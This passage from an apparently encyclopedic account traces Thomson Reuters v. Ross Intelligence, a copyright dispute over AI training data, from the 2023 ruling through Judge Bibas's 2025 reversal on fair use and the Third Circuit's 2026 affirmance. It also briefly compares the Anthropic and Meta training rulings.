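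In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (December 2023), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel warned that many more AI cases would need jury trials if judges could not decide the purpose of training for themselves. The firm thought judges might be more willing to decide the question when a system's output looked very different from its training material. Morrison Foerster was more concerned about jurors' own views of AI, since whichever story about the technology was popular might influence their choice between the two accounts of the public benefit.

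### Expectations of a first trial

News coverage began on the day of the ruling. Reuters, which Thomson Reuters owns, reported that the decision could lead to one of the first trials over the unauthorised use of data to train AI. Thomson Reuters said it looked forward to presenting its evidence to a jury, and called the case one about Ross's "theft" of its commentary and organisational system. Bloomberg Law's *Thomson Reuters Will Head to Trial in AI Model Copyright Battle* (2023) gave a tentative trial date of May 2024. Bloomberg Law disclosed that it also competes with Thomson Reuters.

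Not everyone assumed that the case would reach trial. Daniel Mello, a lawyer at Finnegan, told World IP Review in 2023 that broad denials of summary judgment usually create good conditions for a settlement. But a trial would not have surprised him, because he thought victory had "existential importance" for both companies. That seems overstated for Ross, which had already closed. Mello was more persuasive in arguing that a win for Thomson Reuters would strengthen copyright owners against AI companies that rely on fair use, and that a win for Ross would do the opposite.

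Developers of generative AI could take encouragement from Bibas's reasoning. Farella Braun + Martel noted that many technology companies had told the US Copyright Office that training analyses statistical relationships between words, much as a person reads a book and learns the facts and ideas in it. Ross similarly claimed that its software studied only language patterns. Skadden wrote in *In AI Training Case Brought by Thomson Reuters, Court Denies Summary Judgment* (9 November 2023) that Bibas's framework weighed heavily towards fair use on the first factor. Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp instead stressed his refusal to treat intermediate copying as always transformative. Both readings are fair, since Bibas had accepted Ross's legal theory but had not yet accepted its account of the facts.

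The strongest prediction came in a headline, National Law Review's *AI Versus Westlaw Copyright Bellwether Hurtles Toward Jury* (2023). A bellwether is a case whose result indicates how similar ones will go. The article called Ross a "generative AI startup" and suggested that the trial might produce the first judgment on generative AI and fair use. Morrison Foerster also described the case as one about generative AI, though its own summary said Ross's search engine gave users only verbatim extracts from opinions. Montgomery-Reeves later confirmed that the tool was not generative. This matters because a chatbot may reproduce parts of the books it was trained on, while a tool that can return only judicial opinions is much less likely to show users someone else's protected writing.

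WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, made a different mistake in an informal summary for its 2024 judges' forum. It said that plaintiffs in training cases must show substantial similarity between their work and the AI tool's output, which could be very difficult when a tool has learned from millions of examples. But Bibas compared the headnotes with the Bulk Memo questions, which were training material. A copy made during training can infringe even if the output contains nothing similar. The output mattered to his fair use analysis, which may explain the confusion.

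Skadden was more cautious about the case's wider importance. It expected Thomson Reuters' suit to be the first of its kind to reach trial, but thought the result might have limited value as precedent because headnotes receive only narrow protection. The newer suits against AI companies concerned books and images, which are at the core of copyright. The firm still thought an early decision could influence what companies did and how lawyers argued later cases.

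## Trial preparation, postponement and reversal, 2024 to 2026

After the 2023 ruling, both sides prepared for trial. The tentative trial date of May 2024 slipped to August. The court planned to pick a jury on 23 August and hold a five-day trial in Wilmington, Delaware, from 26 August. The trial would not cover Ross's antitrust counterclaims. In August, Bibas refused to filter out before trial the headnotes that Ross said copyright did not protect, which left the dispute over originality to the jury.

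### The postponement of August 2024

On Tuesday 20 August, Bibas held a Zoom conference with the parties and made several oral rulings that did not appear on the public docket. *Stunning turn of events* (2024), a post on the AI copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, inferred from statements the parties filed the next day that he might have found direct infringement on part of the case, presumably the copying of headnotes. If so, he had decided a question that he had left to the jury eleven months earlier.

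Ross objected and asked for a continuance, while Thomson Reuters wanted to go ahead. Ambrogi (2024) reported that Ross had filed its request under seal, so its reasons are not public. Ross may have wanted time to rework its defence after learning three days before trial that it had lost part of the case, but this is a guess.

Bibas spoke to both sides on the morning of 22 August, the day before jury selection. He then postponed the trial without setting a new date and rescinded all the rulings of 20 August. He invited Thomson Reuters to renew its motions for summary judgment and Ross to renew its motion on fair use. One set of new briefs would cover copyrightability, validity and infringement, and another would cover fair use. He also asked the parties to propose dates for a two-day hearing.

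Bibas later explained briefly that preparing for trial had convinced him that his 2023 decision "had not gone far enough" (Brittain 2025, Reuters). He did not mention the oral rulings.

Ross got its postponement, but the order also gave Thomson Reuters a second chance to win without a jury. In hindsight, this was bad for Ross, because the 2023 opinion had accepted much of Ross's legal theory on fair use, and a jury sitting in August 2024 would probably have received instructions based on that opinion.

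### What Bibas changed in February 2025

Bibas issued his revised opinion on 11 February 2025, and began it by observing that "a wise man knows when he is wrong". He vacated the 2023 opinion's sections on fair use and changed much of the rest. Federal judges may revise a ruling at any time before final judgment.

| Issue | September 2023 | February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originality of headnotes | For the jury, depending on overlap with the opinion | All original, even verbatim quotations |
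| Originality of the Key Number System | For the jury | Original |
| The 1,623 headnotes missing from Thomson Reuters' list | Excluded | Readmitted |
| Headnotes decided without trial | 188 substantially similar, with no finding of infringement | 2,243 infringed, if their copyrights were in force |
| Purpose of Ross's use | For the jury | Not transformative, favours Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the headnotes | For the jury, leaning towards Ross | Favours Ross |
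| Amount taken | For the jury, leaning towards Ross | Favours Ross |
| Effect on the market | For the jury | Favours Thomson Reuters |
| Final decision on fair use | For the jury | For the judge, who rejected the defence |

Bibas said he had changed his mind about originality after comparing a headnote editor to a sculptor. A sculptor makes a copyrightable work from an uncopyrightable block of marble by choosing what to cut away. An editor similarly cuts a long opinion down to one point of law, and that choice expresses the editor's view of what matters. By this reasoning, even a headnote that quotes the judge word for word is original. Bibas also held that the headnotes as a whole were an original compilation because Thomson Reuters had selected and arranged them.

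One weakness of the analogy is that an opinion already contains the words the editor picks out, whereas marble contains no sentences. Someone who quotes the same sentence directly from the opinion has taken nothing from Westlaw, yet the result looks identical to the headnote. Bibas avoided this problem by granting Thomson Reuters nothing on verbatim headnotes and ruling for it only where the memo question closely followed the headnote's language and not the opinion's. Overlap with the opinion therefore still mattered a great deal, but he now considered it when deciding what Ross had copied instead of whether the headnote was original.

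He also changed his view of the Key Number System, because there were many logical ways to organise the law and Thomson Reuters had chosen one. This was true even if a computer program made most of the decisions and the main topics resembled a law school curriculum. The law did not require the arrangement to be novel. But the parties still disputed whether and how Ross had used the system, so he did not find that Ross had infringed it.

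### The count of 2,243 headnotes

This time Bibas compared the memo questions, headnotes and opinions one by one, which led to the biggest practical change. He found actual copying and substantial similarity for 2,243 headnotes because he thought no reasonable jury could disagree, and he listed them in a sealed appendix.

The opinion is slightly inconsistent about how many headnotes Bibas examined. He wrote in one place that he had looked at all 3,384 and in another that he had "slogged through all 2,830". Ross's expert had put 3,384 headnotes in the relevant group, but the parties disagreed about whether valid registrations covered 554 of them, which left 2,830. Montgomery-Reeves later described the 2,243 as part of the 2,830, which would leave 587 undecided.

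Ross argued that the questions had to be virtually identical to the headnotes, a test that the Ninth Circuit uses for works with little protected expression. Bibas preferred a sliding scale, which requires a closer copy when a work contains less protected expression. He also said that, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes and could judge the similarity. That is sensible enough when the texts nearly match, but it would be less persuasive in close cases, where another lawyer might see the texts differently. He said he had left those cases for trial.

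Bibas did not grant Thomson Reuters summary judgment on another 5,367 headnotes. He had ordered Ross to list the headnotes that quoted opinions verbatim or nearly so, and Ross had left these off its list. Thomson Reuters treated the omission as an admission that copyright protected those headnotes. Bibas replied that Ross had not admitted the more important point, that the memo questions copied them.

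He also rejected four other defences:

- Innocent infringement can only reduce damages, and it was unavailable because Westlaw's headnotes carried a copyright notice.
- Copyright misuse means using a copyright against the public interest, usually to stifle competition. Bibas had already ruled, in deciding the antitrust counterclaims, that Ross had not shown this.
- Merger denies protection when an idea can be expressed in so few ways that protecting the words would protect the idea. Bibas thought there were many ways to state a point of law.
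- *Scènes à faire* are stock elements that follow from the nature of a work, such as the damsel in distress in a historical romance. Bibas saw nothing in a judicial opinion that required anyone to reduce it to Westlaw's headnotes.

### Why Ross lost on fair use

In 2023 Bibas had said that Ross's use was transformative if its software only studied language patterns to find quotations. In 2025 he no longer needed to know exactly what the software had learned, because he looked at the broad purpose of the copying, which was to make it easier to build a legal research tool that competed with Westlaw. Ross's tool took a question and returned relevant opinions, which he thought resembled the way Westlaw uses headnotes and key numbers to lead readers to cases.

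Judge Bibas admitted that intermediate copying made the issue "much trickier", since Ross's customers never saw a headnote. But he now gave two reasons for setting aside *Sega*, *Connectix* and *Google v. Oracle*. Those cases concerned computer code, which almost always serves a functional purpose, and the copying in them was necessary for competitors to innovate. Ross had copied prose, and it could have obtained its questions without using headnotes.

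The argument from necessity is the better of the two. Headnotes are not code, but they are also practical tools for finding something else, so they differ from code less than Bibas suggested. Ross had another way to make its training data, which does distinguish the case from *Sega* and did not depend on any disputed fact about Ross's software. Bibas also relied more on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* than he had in 2023, when he declined to "overread" it. Under *Warhol*, this factor is unlikely to favor commercial copying for much the same purpose as the original without some other justification.

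Ross won the fair use factor on the nature of the work because headnotes are less creative than novels or art, and the factor on the amount taken because its tool never showed headnotes to the public. Thomson Reuters won the factor on market effect. Bibas held that Ross meant to create a substitute for Westlaw, and that its copying could also affect a potential market for data to train legal AI. It did not matter whether Thomson Reuters had itself used the headnotes to train AI. Ross had the burden of proving fair use and had failed to show that these markets did not exist or would not be harmed.

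On public benefit, Bibas wrote that judicial opinions were freely available and that the public had "no right to Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law". He had left this question to a jury in 2023.

Bibas then explained that no jury was needed because, once copying was established, the remaining issues were "not ones of historical fact, intent, or factual prediction", but about applying law to facts. This description fits most of the opinion, but it fits the market for training data less well, since whether companies would pay for such data in future looks very much like a factual prediction. Bibas resolved that issue by relying on the burden of proof, finding that Ross had too little evidence to create a dispute that needed a trial.

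In a statement reported in Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025), Thomson Reuters said the court had confirmed that others could not use its editorial content without consent. Sag complained that the opinion "barely engages with the relevant caselaw", but conceded that the finding on market harm might not be entirely unreasonable, given that Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw.

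### The second trial date and the appeal

A smaller trial was still due to begin on 12 May 2025, but Bibas postponed it on 4 April. Ross filed its *Petition for Certification Under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b)* (2025) that month, and the case went to the Third Circuit on an interlocutory appeal. The statute lets a trial judge certify an important and debatable question of law for immediate appeal if that could help end the case sooner, but the appeal court can refuse to hear the appeal.

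At both parties' request, Bibas certified two questions: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System were original as a matter of law, and whether Ross's use of the headnotes was fair. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Third Circuit sets oral argument on June 11 for 1st appeal* (2026) reported that he called both questions "hard under existing precedent". This is consistent with his refusal to send them to a jury, because judges decide even hard questions of law.

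The blog's page on the case lists ten outside briefs for Ross and twelve for Thomson Reuters in the appeal. Ross's supporters included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, technology trade groups and a group of copyright professors, among them the blog's author. Record companies, book publishers and film studios supported Thomson Reuters, as did RELX, which owns the rival research service LexisNexis. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Hammer Ross Over Westlaw Rivalry in AI Copyright Case* (2026) reports that at the hearing on 11 June 2026 the judges were sceptical of Ross and pressed its lawyer on the effect on Westlaw's market, though they also asked Thomson Reuters' lawyer critical questions.

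The panel affirmed on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", and held that the headnotes had the creative spark that copyright requires and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose to compete directly. She noted that Ross's executives had hoped to replace Westlaw and that some law firms had switched. She also wrote that Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its AI search function, WestSearch Plus, a point Bibas had described as disputed.

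Her opinion rested both holdings on "undisputed evidence", so the panel evidently saw no factual conflict that a jury had to resolve before judges could decide originality and fair use. This differed sharply from the 2023 ruling, although much of the evidence was the same. But the appeal was narrower than the original dispute. For purposes of the appeal, Ross did not contest that LegalEase and Morae had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their actions. Ross also did not argue in its briefs that the Key Number System lacked originality, so the panel did not address that question.

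Reactions to the decision mostly followed the sides people had taken in the appeal. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that had filed a brief for Ross, argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong and done a disservice to fair use. The merger objection is serious for headnotes because an editor who must be brief, accurate and close to the court's language may have few good ways to state a simple holding. Ross had framed its appeal around whether anyone can own a short paraphrase of a holding. The objection is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes in the appendix, because Bibas had chosen headnotes whose wording did not appear in the opinions but was closely followed in the memo questions.

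Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which had filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, Madigan (2026) welcomed the panel's reasoning in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. His title goes further than the panel's decision. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges had stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. The reasoning about direct competition could apply to a chatbot that replaces the works it learned from, but would be harder to apply to one whose output has little to do with them.

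### Rehearing and the issues left for trial

PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026) reported that the deadline had been extended. Ross then asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on 2 December, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). Ross's lawyers said they would petition the Supreme Court, which accepts only a small fraction of such requests.

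Neither the 2025 ruling nor the appeal finished the case in Delaware. Bibas had left these matters for trial:

- which of the 2,243 headnotes had copyrights that were still in force and properly registered;
- whether Ross infringed the remaining headnotes, out of 21,787 that Thomson Reuters had accused it of copying;
- whether and how Ross used the Key Number System, and what use it made of the 500 annotated opinions;
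- whether Ross was liable for LegalEase's copying under the contributory and vicarious theories;
- whether Ross wrongly induced LegalEase to break the Westlaw terms on bots and passwords.

Thomson Reuters could avoid some of the work on individual copyrights by suing over Westlaw as a compilation. Bibas said a trial would be needed on the dates and registrations if Thomson Reuters sought damages for particular headnotes. Ross could still contest the facts of copying for headnotes outside the appendix, but the ruling had rejected fair use, which was its main defence and the issue that made the planned 2024 trial important to other AI companies.

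### Judges and juries in later training cases

Judges also decided fair use in the two best-known rulings on generative AI training, both from the federal court in San Francisco in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held on summary judgment that training language models on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. He planned a trial over the pirated copies, but Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion before it took place.

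In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria granted Meta summary judgment on fair use, largely because the authors who had sued offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He warned that authors with better evidence might win. Weak evidence about the market had also helped Bibas reach a decision without a jury, though he ruled against Ross.
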